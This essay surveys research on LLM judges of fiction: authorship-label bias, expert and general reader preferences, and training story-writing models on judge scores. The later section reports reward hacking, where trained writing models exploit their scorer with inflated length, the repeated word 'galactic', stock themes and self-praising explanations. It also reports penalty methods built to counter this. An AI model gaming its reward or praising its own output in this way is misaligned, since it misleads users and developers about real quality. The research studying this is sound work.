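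Another exercise forbids the letter "e." Wright's version obeys the rule and GPT-4's breaks it nine times. The models chose GPT-4's version in 11 of 38 judgments with correct labels and 23 of 36 with swapped labels. Haverals and Martin see this as leniency toward a supposed human author. But language models are bad at checking individual letters, and GPT-4o mini praised the passage for leaving out "e" throughout. The models may have missed the mistakes and relied on the label. People chose GPT-4's version less often when the labels were swapped, in 6 of 33 judgments compared with 12 of 31, but with so few judgments the difference could be chance.

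In the second experiment, the researchers compared 5,846 pairs of explanations. In each pair, the same model discussed the same two passages, first with correct authorship labels and then with the labels swapped. The model's choice changed in 32.5% of pairs. When both explanations discussed whether the passages followed the rules of the style, the model switched which passage it favored on that point 30.1% of the time. On clarity, it switched only 9.0% of the time, perhaps because a hard passage remains hard to read whoever wrote it. The models wrote these reasons after choosing, so the reasons may not show what caused the choice.

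Reading a judge's explanations is a poor way to check for attribution bias, because they may not mention the label that changed its verdict. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) attached invented labels to answers and stories and checked whether six judges mentioned the labels in their explanations. On pairs of Reddit stories from LitBench, the judges almost never mentioned a text's supposed author, even when swapping the labels changed their verdicts.

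### Three stories in the style of Roald Dahl

*Machines Prefer Humans as Literary Authors* (Rospocher, Salgaro and Rebora, 2026) used whole stories and a questionnaire instead of a choice between two passages. ChatGPT wrote three Italian fairy tales in the style of Roald Dahl. The researchers presented each story as the work of a human, an AI, or a human and an AI together. Each of four models filled in the questionnaire 100 times for every combination of story and stated author, for a total of 3,600 questionnaires.

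Nine questions asked for ratings from 1 to 7 on qualities such as beautiful, exciting and boring. Four asked about literary value on a scale from 1 to 5, including whether the story could win a prize and whether schools should teach it. The last six covered inclusiveness, and only one of these used a scale. This table shows how much higher the stories scored with a human label than with an AI label, averaging the published scores and reversing "boring" and "irrelevant" so that a positive number always favors the human label:

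| Judge | Aesthetic qualities (1 to 7) | Literary value (1 to 5) | Overall inclusiveness (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.68 | 1.19 | 0.57 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.49 | 0.29 | 0.13 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.13 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.06 | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| All four | 0.35 | 0.59 | 0.25 |

Every average score is higher with the human label, but the gaps vary greatly. Gemini's average score for whether a story could win a prize was 3.73 with a human label and 2.08 with an AI label. GPT-4o mini rated the stories almost equally beautiful under both labels (6.33 and 6.24), but rated the human-labeled ones more likely to win a prize. A judge may predict that critics and prize juries would reject an AI's story without rating the story itself any lower. That would be a reasonable answer to the question, so the literary value scores are weaker evidence of bias than they seem.

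On the aesthetic questions, text credited to a human and an AI scored only slightly lower than text credited to a human alone. For "beautiful," the average across the four models was 5.34 for a human, 5.25 for a human and an AI, and 4.92 for an AI alone. For winning a prize, the joint label scored 2.71, about halfway between 3.09 for a human and 2.35 for an AI.

The inclusiveness result has a simpler explanation. That question began "Considering the stated authorship," so the models were instructed to take the label into account. On yes-or-no questions about discrimination, violence and suitability for children, the label made little difference.

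All three stories came from the same model and the same prompt, which asked for several forms of discrimination. Running each judge 100 times shows how consistently it responds to these stories, but not whether it would respond the same way to others. The study also had no unlabeled condition, so the results could reflect a bonus for human authorship, a penalty for AI authorship, or both.

### Liking the style and marking down the label

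These results are compatible with a blind preference for machine text, because a judge can like machine-like prose and still give a text a lower score when the prompt attributes it to an AI. In the science fiction exercise, the models chose GPT-4's passage in 30 of 38 blind judgments, 18 of 39 with correct labels, and 33 of 39 with swapped labels, which attributed GPT-4's passage to a human.

That exercise is an unusually clear case. Across all 30 styles, the 13 models had no blind preference for GPT-4's passages, and the 14 models in the second experiment only slightly preferred machine text. Both groups were also judging how well a passage matched a style, not how good it was. So the evidence that judges reward the style but penalize the label comes mostly from comparing different experiments. Adding labels to the Reddit stories or the five-sentence stories would test this more directly.

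The results still count against a general preference for machine authors, and a judge may not even prefer text labeled with its own name. In *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations*, Saraf, Rezvani Boroujeni and colleagues (2025) had ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude each write ten short blog posts and then vote for the best post on each topic. Gemini chose its own posts 45.3% of the time without labels, but only 11.3% of the time with correct labels. It favored posts labeled "Claude," and gave ChatGPT's posts 60.7% of its votes when they carried that label. Ten topics is a small sample, so the exact figures could easily change, but the direction suggests that the models respond to reputation.

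Judges can, however, favor work that is labeled as their own. In the experiment on story ingredients, Chae and colleagues took selections that a judge had scored about equally without labels and labeled them either "your own selection" or the work of "another language model." Selections with the "own" label scored an average of 0.43 points higher on a scale from 1 to 7. Whether the judge had actually made the selection made no significant difference. All ten judges gave higher scores under the "own" label, but GPT-5.5 mainly lowered its scores under the "other" label, while Claude Opus 4.7 mainly raised its scores under the "own" label.

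The labels don't explain why judges prefer machine fiction in blind comparisons, because those judges saw no labels. The claim about loyalty does have limits, though, because judges seem to favor text labeled as their own over text labeled as another AI's, but mark down text labeled "AI" when the alternative is labeled "human."

### Why a label changes the score

Haverals and Martin suggest that models learned this bias from their training data, where people often criticize AI writing. A prompt that mentions AI could then lead the model to repeat such criticism whatever the passage is like. They also suggest that training on human ratings teaches models to defer to people. Both ideas are plausible, but the study tested neither. Comparing base models with post-trained versions would help distinguish them, since only the second requires post-training.

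Part of the effect may also come from models assuming that almost any information in a prompt is relevant. *The Silent Judge* (2025), an earlier paper on the experiment with invented labels, reports GPT-4o's verdicts on 100 pairs of stories from LitBench. Swapping the labels "human" and "LLM" changed how often GPT-4o chose the first story by 16 points. Marioriyad and colleagues report a shift of the same size when they swapped labels dating the stories to 1950 and 2025. Swapping the dates shifted Claude 3 Haiku's choices by 71 points.

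A judge could also guess who wrote a text without being told, and the judges of the five-sentence stories usually guessed right when asked. A guess of "machine" might lower a score as a label does. Those judges still preferred the machine stories, so any such penalty was too small to cancel their preference, though it may have weakened it. Nobody knows whether judges make these guesses while scoring without being asked to.

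### Smaller effects in newer judges

The judges in the Queneau and Dahl experiments date from 2025 or earlier. *Same Text, Different Filename* (Popov, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon on nonfiction, changing only the filename, for example from "Document" to "Document_from_ChatGPT." The models scored writing quality from 0 to 10.

Judges scored 90 machine-written texts 0.11 to 0.13 points lower when the filename named an AI than when it named a person. On four documents that Popov wrote without AI, an AI filename lowered GPT's scores by 0.09 and Gemini's by 0.20 but raised Claude's by 0.12, compared with a neutral or human filename.

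The effects on single documents were larger than these averages. Claude scored one short exam answer 0.75 points higher when the filename named Claude than when it named a rival, but scored a book excerpt 0.56 points lower. Averaged over many texts, such a judge would look almost unbiased, even though individual writers still received higher or lower scores because of the label.

Newer models may be less sensitive to labels, but a filename is a weaker hint than a direct statement that an AI wrote the story. A label also has less influence when the judge scores one document at a time than when it makes a close choice between two passages. Repeating the Queneau experiment with current models would show how much sensitivity to labels has changed.

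The text sometimes affected scores more than the filename did. Even when neutral filenames hid the author's name, and after adjusting for each judge's strictness and each writer's overall quality, GPT scored texts by its own company's model 0.34 points higher than expected, and Gemini scored its own company's texts 0.55 points higher. Claude scored its own company's texts 0.28 points lower than expected.

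### Hiding or revealing authorship

Most evaluations should hide authorship from the judge, as Saraf and colleagues recommend. Suppose a story contest used Gemini 2.0 Flash as its judge and asked entrants to disclose their use of AI. Judging by the results for the Dahl stories, an entrant who disclosed using AI would lose to someone who submitted an equally good machine-written story under a human name. The organizers can still collect the disclosure but should keep it from the judge.

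To hide authorship, evaluators should remove the author field from every text rather than mark some authors as "unknown." Marioriyad and colleagues found that judges generally ranked "unknown" below both "human" and "LLM." Evaluators should also remove bylines and signatures and replace filenames that reveal the author. When a model revises its own draft, the conversation reveals the author, so it is safer to score the result in a new conversation.

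None of this corrects a preference for machine-like prose, because the style remains in the text after the label is removed. Popov notes that favorite words, em dashes and rhythm are harder to remove than metadata. Adding an "AI" label to offset that preference would be a mistake, because the size of the penalty depends on the judge and the text. In the second Queneau experiment, the shift ranged from 70 points toward the human label to almost 7 points away from it, depending on the pair of judge and writer.

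Sometimes the judge needs to know who wrote a text, for example to assess whether a student's work has improved. Evaluators can then measure the label's effect by having the judge score a sample of texts twice, with the author labels swapped the second time, just as they already swap the order of two stories.

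## Which human readers disagree with the judges

Many language model judges prefer machine-written prose even when the author's name is hidden. Whether this preference is a mistake depends on which readers we compare them with. Writers with graduate training usually reject the standard style of chat models. Readers without that training often share the judges' preference, though less strongly.

### The same excerpts, two groups of readers

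In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) had both kinds of reader compare the same texts. The texts came from the experiment in which 28 MFA writers and three models from 2024 (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) imitated 50 acclaimed authors. For each imitation of up to 450 words, the writer or model received 20 passages by the author, a description of the author's style, and a detailed summary of what to write.

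The trained readers were the same 28 writers, who never judged their own work. The 516 general readers had college degrees and lived in the United States or Britain. Three trained readers and 19 general readers judged each of the 150 pairs without knowing who had written each excerpt. The table shows which excerpt they considered better written. The last two rows cover models that the researchers had trained further on one author's books.

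| Machine text by | Readers | Odds ratio for choosing it | Share of choices | Agreement within the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted models | Trained | 0.13 | 27% | 0.41 |
| Prompted models | General | 1.82 | 57% | 0.08 |
| Further-trained models | Trained | 1.87 | 58% | 0.67 |
| Further-trained models | General | 5.42 | 70% | 0.12 |

The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so something that happens 80% of the time has odds of 4. An odds ratio divides one set of odds by another. Here it is the odds of choosing the machine excerpt divided by the odds of choosing the human one. A ratio of 1 means no preference, and a ratio below 1 favors the human text. Because readers had to choose one of the two, the second odds are just the first turned upside down:

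odds ratio = (p / (1 − p))²

where p is the share of choices that went to the machine excerpt. The square makes a preference look larger than it is. Chakrabarty and colleagues describe the trained readers' ratios as six- to eight-fold preferences for human writing, but a ratio of 0.13 corresponds to a p of about 0.27. The trained readers therefore chose the human excerpt a little less than three times as often as the machine one. The formula also reproduces the 58% and 70% that the researchers publish for the further-trained models.

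These shares are lower than the 82.7% preference for human writing that Chakrabarty and Dhillon report for the trained readers, probably because the higher figure counts pairs instead of individual votes. If most of the three readers favored the human text in 124 of the 150 pairs, that would give 82.7%, even though some readers in those pairs voted the other way.

The agreement figures are kappas, so 0 is the level expected by chance. The trained readers' kappa of 0.41 implies that two of them chose the same excerpt roughly 77% of the time. The general readers' kappa of 0.08 implies about 55%, so one general reader's choice is almost no help in predicting another's.

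The general readers still had a preference as a group, since chance would be very unlikely to produce 57% in 2,850 choices. Chakrabarty and colleagues attribute the low agreement to the diversity of ordinary taste. Hasty reading could also contribute. Random choices pull a result toward 50%, so careful general readers may have had a stronger preference than 57%.

The experiment included no LLM judges, but its results can be roughly compared with the Writing Quality benchmark, where GPT-4o chose a model's paragraph over a published author's 92.5% of the time. General readers in the experiment chose the machine text 57% of the time. The gap is large, though the benchmark used different paragraphs and more distinguished human authors. With the Reddit stories, too, a judge favored the machine stories by a wider margin than the readers did. It is therefore too strong to say that ordinary readers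 agree with the judges.

### After training on an author's books

The trained readers changed their verdict when the machine's style changed. Chakrabarty and colleagues bought the complete works of 30 of the authors, all living, and split the books into passages of 250 to 650 words. GPT-4o described what happened in each passage, and the researchers then fine-tuned it (trained it further) to write the passage from the description. They made a separate model for each author and left out the passages that the human writers had imitated. Each model wrote one excerpt, which readers compared with three human imitations of the same author.

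The trained readers now chose the machine excerpt 58% of the time for quality and 74% for closeness to the author's style. The general readers chose it 70% and 80% of the time. Chakrabarty and Dhillon report a 62% preference for the fine-tuned text among the trained readers.

Both rounds included machine-written excerpts, and nobody told the readers which ones they were. So the trained readers' earlier dislike must have been mostly of the style of ordinary chat models, not of something all machine writing shares. Results from the detector Pangram support this. It flagged 97% of the prompted excerpts as machine-written but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones. Among the prompted excerpts, trained readers chose those with higher Pangram scores less often, while general readers did not penalize high-scoring text.

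Clichés explain only part of the trained readers' response. Cliché density accounted for 16.4% of the link between the detector's score and their choices, and all three style features the researchers measured accounted for 25.4%. Most of what put these readers off is still unidentified. It could include the unnecessary exposition that writers kept cutting from the LAMP drafts.

The fine-tuned models had a considerable advantage because they had learned from nearly everything an author had published, while the human writers worked from 20 passages. The human writers were also imitating someone else's voice, so the result does not show how the models would compare with the writers' own best work. The winning style came from human books, so the experiment shows that a model can reproduce prose that trained readers admire, which is a smaller achievement than inventing it.

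The trained readers' new preference for the machine text on quality is also less certain than the reversal suggests. The confidence interval for how often they chose it runs from about 52% to 63%, and the result rests on 30 machine excerpts, each used three times. The two rounds also differed in their authors and models, since only GPT-4o could be fine-tuned. It is safer to conclude that trained readers stopped preferring the human text than that they clearly came to prefer the machine's.

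Their agreement rose to 0.67 in this round, although their votes split 58 to 42. They usually preferred the same excerpt in each pair, which was sometimes the human's and sometimes the machine's. These readers seem to share a standard that has little to do with who wrote the text.

LLM judges would be worth testing on the fine-tuned excerpts. If they reward the chat-model style itself, they should score these excerpts lower than the prompted ones. They would then disagree with both groups of readers, and we could call the judges' preference a mistake without choosing between expert and popular taste.

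### What each group looks for

The readers in this experiment also explained their choices in a few sentences. According to Chakrabarty and Dhillon, the general readers mostly mentioned flow, organization and clarity. They often called a text "easier to follow" or said that it moved them, without saying how. The trained readers wrote about narrative voice, the characters' inner lives, imagery and syntax, and whether these served the meaning. Part of this difference is vocabulary, because writing programs teach students to discuss fiction in these terms, but the two groups also chose different texts.

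Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025), in *The Reader is the Metric*, tried to identify readers' priorities from their scores alone. They combined five existing datasets, with 1,471 stories and 101 readers, and measured 17 features of each story. These include sentence length, ease of reading, variety of vocabulary, the range of themes, changes in emotion, and how predictable the text is to a small Llama model. The basic idea is that each reader values a story according to a weighted sum:

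U = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₁₇x₁₇

Here x₁ to x₁₇ are the story's features, and w₁ to w₁₇ are the weights that this reader gives them. In practice, the researchers took each pair of stories that a reader had scored differently, subtracted one story's features from the other's, and trained a model on the differences to predict which story the reader preferred. They used a random forest, a collection of decision trees, because it predicted preferences better than a simple weighted sum. They took the features that helped most with the prediction to be the ones the reader cared about.

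Marco and colleagues found two groups of readers, which they call "surface-focused" and "holistic." The surface-focused readers were mostly non-experts, and their choices depended on readability, sentence complexity and variety of vocabulary. The holistic readers were mostly experts, and their choices depended more on how themes develop, the variety of rhetorical devices, and the rise and fall of emotion. This resembles the result for the five-sentence stories, where the number of different words mattered to general readers but hardly to experts.

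However, the weights show how much a feature matters to a reader, not whether the reader likes it. Readability could matter equally to a reader who likes easy prose and one who finds it dull. So the method can show that experts and non-experts attend to different things, but not that non-experts want simpler stories.

The datasets are a bigger problem, because each had only one kind of reader. Business students rated film synopses, and crowd workers rated a large collection of short narratives. Literary critics rated synopses by GPT-4 and the novelist Patricio Pron, and other experts rated the stories from *Art or Artifice?* If the film synopses differed mainly in how readable they were, readability would predict anyone's scores, including a critic's. Some of the apparent difference between readers may therefore come from the texts. Chakrabarty and colleagues avoided this by giving expert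 and lay readers the same pairs.

### Six stories and 1,682 readers

*Bot or not* (Sydney Sears and Deena Skolnick Weisberg, 2026), a Villanova University study published in *Judgment and Decision Making*, is the largest recent experiment on ordinary readers of whole stories. Each of 1,682 adults read one of six short stories, three by people and three by ChatGPT on comparable themes. To test the effect of a label as well as the stories themselves, the researchers told each reader that a human or an AI had written the story, and sometimes this was false. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East describes the published version in *AI-Generated Stories Beat Human-Written Ones on Quality Ratings, Study Finds*.

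Readers rated the ChatGPT stories about 6% higher for quality and 8% higher for engagement, according to Il Foglio's *If the stories written by AI are more in line* (2026). They also rated stories about 3% higher when they believed a human had written them. ChatGPT stories labeled as human-written got the highest ratings, according to the publisher's statement in The Star's *People cannot tell whether short stories are generated by AI* (2026). These readers behaved much like the LLM judges in the experiments with labels, preferring ChatGPT's prose but giving lower ratings to stories they thought were written by AI.

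The study had so many readers that its averages for these six stories are probably accurate. But three human stories can't represent human fiction, and a different three might have beaten ChatGPT's. The small number of stories limits this study, just as the small number of experts limits the study of five-sentence stories.

In two further experiments, 905 people each read a human story and a ChatGPT story on the same theme and guessed which was which. They were right about 40% of the time in one experiment and 52% in the other. The 40% result is worse than chance, though the preprint's abstract describes the results as no better than chance. If several hundred people took part in that experiment, a score that low is unlikely to be an accident. It would mean that many readers noticed a difference between the stories but drew the wrong conclusion, perhaps by assuming that the story they liked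 better was the human one.

People who said they knew a lot about AI were better at guessing whether a machine had written a text, but people who said they knew a lot about fiction were not. This doesn't contradict the results for trained readers, because rating oneself as an expert on fiction is very different from completing a graduate writing program, and recognizing a machine's work is a different skill from judging its quality.

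It is less clear why readers preferred the ChatGPT stories. Holloway, in *AI-Generated Stories Outperform Human Writing in Reader Ratings*, notes that much of the speculation assumes many readers prefer clarity and simplicity to complexity and nuance. Il Foglio also describes machine texts as easier to understand. It quotes Cameron Jones, a psychologist at Stony Brook University who was not involved, who thinks models please so many people because they learn to act like an average, inoffensive person. Chat models tend to state their themes openly, which would make a story easier to follow, but testing this explanation would require versions of the same story with and without the stated theme.

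Other evidence on general readers points mostly in the same direction. Chakrabarty and colleagues cite a blind quiz by *The New York Times* in which 54% of more than 86,000 readers preferred the machine-written passages. The fantasy author Mark Lawrence ran a smaller test on his blog with eight stories of about 350 words each. PC Gamer's *Oh great, readers preferred AI-written short stories* reports that his readers preferred the machine-written stories to those by award-winning authors. Visitors to a fantasy author's blog have presumably read plenty of fantasy, so people who often read fiction can prefer machine-written stories too.

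An earlier study found the opposite. In 2024, the health communication researchers Haoran Chu and Sixiao Liu gave people two versions of the same stories, one written by a person and one by ChatGPT. In the University of Florida's *People Hate Stories They Think Were Written by AI*, Chu describes the machine versions as logical and coherent but less engaging than the human ones. Models have improved since then, which could explain the different results, but so could the choice of stories, since most of these studies used so few.

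### Whose taste should be the standard

Trained readers have a clear advantage as a standard because they agree with each other much more than general readers do. A benchmark that labels one of two stories as better needs other readers to reach the same verdict. Agreement among general readers has a kappa of 0.08, so a label from one of them is little more than that person's opinion, and a judge that disagrees with it has not obviously made an error. Trained readers' verdict also changed when the machine's style changed, so we can't dismiss it as prejudice against machines.

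But agreement doesn't make a group right. The three LLM judges of the five-sentence stories agreed with each other more closely than the two experts did, but that doesn't prove the judges had better taste. People who have learned the same rules tend to agree whether or not the rules are good. All but one of the 28 trained readers had completed or were studying for an MFA, and they were all between 25 and 35 and lived in the United States. Romance editors or children's librarians might agree with each other just as closely and prefer different excerpts.

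Chakrabarty and Dhillon interviewed 21 of these writers after telling them that they had preferred machine text. Many said that they could no longer reliably distinguish good machine writing from human writing, and some questioned their own criteria for good writing. Several moved from valuing the finished text toward valuing the writer's process and intention, which a judge that sees only the text can't assess.

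The argument for relying on general readers is that most fiction is for them. Chakrabarty and colleagues consider their college-educated readers closer to the book-buying public than the MFA writers are. If an app writes bedtime stories for parents to read aloud, the parents' opinion matters more than a literary magazine's. On this view, a judge that favors clear, sentimental and tidy stories may serve its audience well. Many of the readers in the kitsch study enjoyed GPT-4o's stories more than the prize-winning ones.

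A majority preference is still a poor guide when the majority is small. If 57% of choices go to the machine text and a judge always chooses it, the judge will be wrong for the other 43%. Using its verdicts to train models or select stories would then give the readers who made those choices less and less of what they like. Based on their results, Marco and colleagues similarly recommend evaluations that take the type of reader into account. For example, a benchmark could report separate scores for trained and general readers, because a single average would describe neither group.

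The general readers also judged almost entirely on first impressions. The Villanova readers rated one story each, and the excerpts by MFA writers and models were shorter than two pages of a novel. As with the five-sentence stories, readers who see so little text have few chances to tire of a repeated name or phrase.

Close reading can distort judgment too, and it may have done so for the writers who ranked the LAMP paragraphs. A person looking for clichés will find them in good books, but most people don't read fiction that way. For a short speech or a story that someone will read once, the first impression may be what counts.

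The evidence from book sales conflicts, though sales might seem a better guide than ratings. Holloway describes a study by Tuhin Chakrabarty of more than 14,000 self-published books, in which those with signs of machine writing sold less than human-written ones. Readers may tire of machine prose over the length of a book, people who publish machine-written books may spend less time on editing and marketing, or buyers may avoid books they suspect. Marketplace's *Can you tell the difference between human- and AI-written fiction?* (2026) reports that authors have lost book deals after being accused of using AI.

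In an experiment by Martin Abel and a colleague, by contrast, people's stated opinions had little effect on their behavior. The researchers gave 654 people part of a short story, told them it was written by a human or by AI, and asked how much money or effort they would give up to finish it. The AI label lowered people's ratings of the story but not the time they spent reading or the amount they would give up, even among the 36% who said they valued human writing more. Ratings may therefore partly reflect what people think they ought to prefer.

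None of these studies separates the effect of training from that of exposure. Trained readers have usually also read more fiction than general readers and, in several experiments, far more machine prose. Researchers could ask general readers to read a few dozen human and machine stories over several weeks and compare their first ratings with their last. If the preference for machine stories faded, that would suggest that general readers come to share the experts' view with practice, and that this view is more than the taste of a small profession. If the preference lasted, the two groups would want different things from a story, and anyone building a judge would have to decide which readers it is for.

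## Training writing models on judges' verdicts, and training better judges

When developers train a writing model on a judge's scores, the model writes thousands of new stories and learns from the highest-scoring ones, so a small bias can grow. The new stories can also trigger flaws in the judge that no test on existing stories would reveal.

### How a scorer's taste becomes a writing style

The usual method is reinforcement learning. For each prompt, the model writes a group of drafts, and the scorer gives each draft a number. The advantage of a draft is its score minus the average score of its group:

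advantage of draft i = rᵢ − (r₁ + r₂ + … + r_G) / G

Here rᵢ is the draft's score and G is the number of drafts. The training program then adjusts the model to make the wording of drafts with a positive advantage more likely and the wording of the others less likely. The adjusted model writes new drafts, and the cycle repeats, often hundreds of times.

Suppose 16 drafts are equally good, but four end with a moral, and the scorer gives those four 3.4 and the rest 3.0. The average is 3.1, so the drafts with a moral have an advantage of 0.3 and the others −0.1. After the update, the model writes morals slightly more often. If the scorer keeps rewarding them, nearly every story will eventually have one.

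Training uses only the differences between scores within a group of drafts, so some of a judge's biases have no effect. A judge that gives every machine story a perfect 5, as Llama 3.3 did on several qualities of the Reddit stories, produces advantages of zero. A preference for machine text over human text also has no direct effect when one model wrote all the drafts. Training depends on which machine drafts score higher than others, so the EQ-Bench grader's choice of Kimi K2's overloaded story over Gemini's plainer one is more relevant than any comparison with a human author.

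The scorer can be a prompted LLM judge, whose taste comes from its general training and which developers can steer by rewriting the instructions. It can also be a reward model, which developers train on pairs of texts where someone has already chosen the better one. Most reward models output a single number. Training fits these numbers to the Bradley-Terry formula, which turns the scores of texts A and B into a probability:

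P(A is preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

A one-point lead for A means that A has a 73% chance of being preferred. A generative reward model, which lies between the two types, is an LLM that developers have trained on such pairs to write a critique and then a verdict.

### Reward hacking and evolving penalties

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) trained a Qwen model to write stories and recorded how it exploited its scorer. The scorer was a LitBench reward model trained on votes on Reddit stories, not on another model's verdicts. At each of 200 steps, the writing model produced 16 drafts for each of 32 prompts. As a separate check on quality, the model GLM 5.2 graded saved versions of the writing model on EQ-Bench's creative writing test.

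One run used the reward model alone. The other used a method called Dynalize, which adds penalties for flaws as they emerge. Every five steps, GLM 5.2 reads 32 recent drafts, each marked as above or below the average of its group. It looks for a flaw that the higher-scoring drafts share and describes it so that another model can check for it in a single story. The flaw has to appear in drafts for at least two prompts, and a second check discards any description that overlaps with an existing one. A smaller Qwen model then checks every new draft against the full list, and the training score becomes

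score = reward model's score − 0.5 × (number of penalties that apply)

A penalty leaves the list once none of the sampled drafts triggers it. The fiction run produced 15 penalties, including these:

| Step added | Flaw | What happened in the stories |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Pseudo-profound dialogue | Characters exchanged dramatic lines that were circular or contradictory |
| 25, 45 | Inflated length | Stories ran past 2,000 words, with extra scenes and repeated epilogues |
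| 40 | Cosmic stakes | Modest premises grew into threats to the planet, as with a sheep whose existence saves a continent |
| 50 | Sentimental epilogue | Paragraphs of reflection after the climax repeated the theme and closed on a poetic line |
| 55 | Dialogue as philosophy | Characters lectured each other at length |
| 85 | World as metaphor | A whole society existed to illustrate one emotional lesson |
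| 95 | Instant conversion | A villain or skeptic gave in after a short speech, often in tears |
| 135 | Hidden heroism | A late revelation turned the protagonist's wrongdoing into a noble sacrifice |

Several of these exaggerate familiar machine-like habits, especially stated themes and comforting endings. Even a scorer trained on human votes can evidently reinforce them. But the Qwen model had already been through post-training, so it probably had some of these habits from the start, and the reward model only needed to favor them slightly.

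The inflated length is surprising, because Fein and colleagues had balanced LitBench's training pairs so that the longer story won no more often than the shorter one. But they had also removed stories of more than 2,048 tokens, or roughly 1,500 words. A draft of 2,000 words or more was therefore longer than any story the reward model was trained on. When Fein and colleagues tested their best reward model on stories of 1,500 to 3,000 words, it did no better than guessing.

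These were the results of the two runs:

| Training | Reward model's score, late in training | EQ-Bench: best version | EQ-Bench: average, steps 150–200 | EQ-Bench: step 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone | 12.19 | 58.9 | 56.0 | 54.8 |
| With penalties | 10.93 | 62.1 | 60.8 | 60.5 |

When training used only the reward model, the reward score kept rising while the EQ-Bench score fell, which is the usual sign of reward hacking. By the end, almost all the stories contained the word "galactic," whatever the prompt. The share of the writing model's private reasoning texts that mentioned the Reddit forum behind the prompts also rose, from 1% to 59%, although the reward model never scored the reasoning.

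The benefit of the penalties is less certain than the spread of "galactic", which is a simple count. GLM 5.2 both wrote the penalties and graded the results, so part of the 4.8-point gain in the late average may reflect GLM's own biases. In a parallel experiment on counseling, two other graders confirmed the benefit. Baldo and colleagues do not report that check for fiction, and no people compared the stories.

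Stopping early would have avoided much of the damage. The best version from the run without penalties scored 58.9, only 1.9 points below the penalized model's average late in training. But developers need an independent test to know when to stop, because the damage doesn't show in the reward model's score.

### Longer answers and self-praise in Writing-Zero

Inflated length also appeared in an earlier experiment on Chinese writing tasks. In *Writing-Zero*, Jia, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained the same base model, Qwen3-32B, in two runs with different rewards. In one run, a conventional reward model gave each draft a single number. In the other, a generative reward model compared drafts in pairs by writing criteria for the task, then a critique, then a score out of 10 for each draft. Each draft in a group earned +1 if it beat a reference draft chosen at random from that group, and −1 otherwise.

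The researchers measured how much of each response was "redundant explanation," text in which the model justifies or praises its own work. The table also includes a model trained on example responses without reinforcement learning. The in-house score comes from a separate reward model that the researchers say agrees well with human ratings.

| Training | Mean length | Self-explanation | WritingBench | In-house test |
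|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-number reward | 1,872 | 417 | 8.87 | 2.83 |
| Pairwise reward | 1,292 | 58 | 8.29 | 3.84 |
| Example responses only | 1,251 | 125 | 8.56 | 3.31 |

The paper does not state the unit of length. If the total includes the self-explanation, in which the model tells users how well it has served them, that explanation accounts for 359 of the 580 units that separate the first two models, or about 62%.

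Early in the single-number run, some responses turned into unreadable gibberish. WritingBench, a public benchmark scored by a language model, still gave the resulting model the highest score in the comparison. Heilig wrote nonsense deliberately to test how GPT rates prose, but in this run reinforcement learning produced it unintentionally, and the benchmark score didn't reveal it.

We can't attribute the shorter, cleaner responses entirely to the pairwise judge, because the two runs also used different training algorithms. The human evidence is weaker still. It covers two other models, both of which had learned from examples before reinforcement learning. People preferred the pairwise-trained model in 28 of 166 comparisons and the model trained on single-number scores in 18, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They called the rest ties.

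The pairwise judge led to better results even though it was less accurate on existing texts. It picked the preferred text in 57.5% of creative writing pairs, compared with 64.7% for the single-number model. A scorer's accuracy on a fixed test set is therefore a poor guide to how well it will work in training, which pushes the writing model toward texts that the scorer overrates.

Baldo and colleagues found further evidence of this in counseling. They added about 15,000 pairs to their reward model's training data to correct the flaws they had found. Its accuracy rose only from 78.5% to 78.6%, and a new writing model exploited it again, mostly through different flaws.

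### Reward models trained on writers' edits

A trained judge can still be more useful than a prompted one if it learns from readers whose taste matters to the developer, but it has to do more than detect machine writing.

Chakrabarty and colleagues trained reward models on the LAMP corpus, in which writers with MFA training had edited machine paragraphs. Each of the 1,000 training examples contains a draft and its edited version, both scored for quality from 1 to 10. The models learned to choose the edited version, to predict the scores, or both. A small model that learned both tasks did best overall, averaging 74.3% on the Writing Quality benchmark, where ready-made judges had done poorly.

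The table compares it with the AI detector Pangram, a prompted GPT-4o, and Fein and colleagues' reward model, which learned from Reddit votes. All figures are percentages of correct choices, and guessing would give 50%.

| Dataset | Edit-trained model | Pangram | GPT-4o | Reddit-trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic Mirror (author or machine) | 99.8 | 100.0 | 7.5 | 50.2 |
| Style Mimic (author or student) | 67.3 | 47.3 | 47.7 | 66.8 |
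| Art or Artifice (whole stories) | 80.6 | 72.6 | 56.2 | 47.2 |
| LAMP-test (drafts and edits) | 72.6 | 56.5 | 37.8 | 47.8 |
| LM Arena (two machine answers) | 51.0 | 48.4 | 55.4 | 53.8 |
| Average | 74.3 | 65.0 | 40.9 | 53.1 |

The edit-trained model's average is 33 points higher than GPT-4o's, but more than half of that gain comes from Synthetic Mirror, where a detector gets every pair right. The model's average is about 9 points higher than that of Pangram, an AI-text detector. That lead comes mainly from the edited drafts and from the pairs in which people wrote both texts, so the model learned something besides how to detect AI text. On LM Arena, the model does no better than guessing, so it learned little from writers' edits about what that site's users prefer.

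The best evidence comes from a test on new text, all of it machine-written, so the reward model could not do well by detecting human authorship. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B wrote 100 drafts of fiction, nonfiction and marketing copy. Versions of these models trained on LAMP edits then revised each draft 20 times. For each draft, three of nine professional writers ranked the original, a randomly chosen revision, and the revision with the highest reward score.

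The highest-scoring revision had an average rank of 1.58, the random revision 2.09 and the original 2.26. The writers agreed with the reward model's preference 66% of the time overall, and 72.2% when the scores differed by more than one point. An individual writer agreed only 55% of the time when the scores differed by half a point or less, and 80% when they differed by more than three points.

Some of that agreement may come from a preference for revised over unrevised text, since the researchers had discarded every revision that scored below its draft. The difference between the best revision and the random one is better evidence that the score measures quality. The nine writers came from the same kind of graduate program as the people who made the edits, so the test does not show whether other readers would agree.

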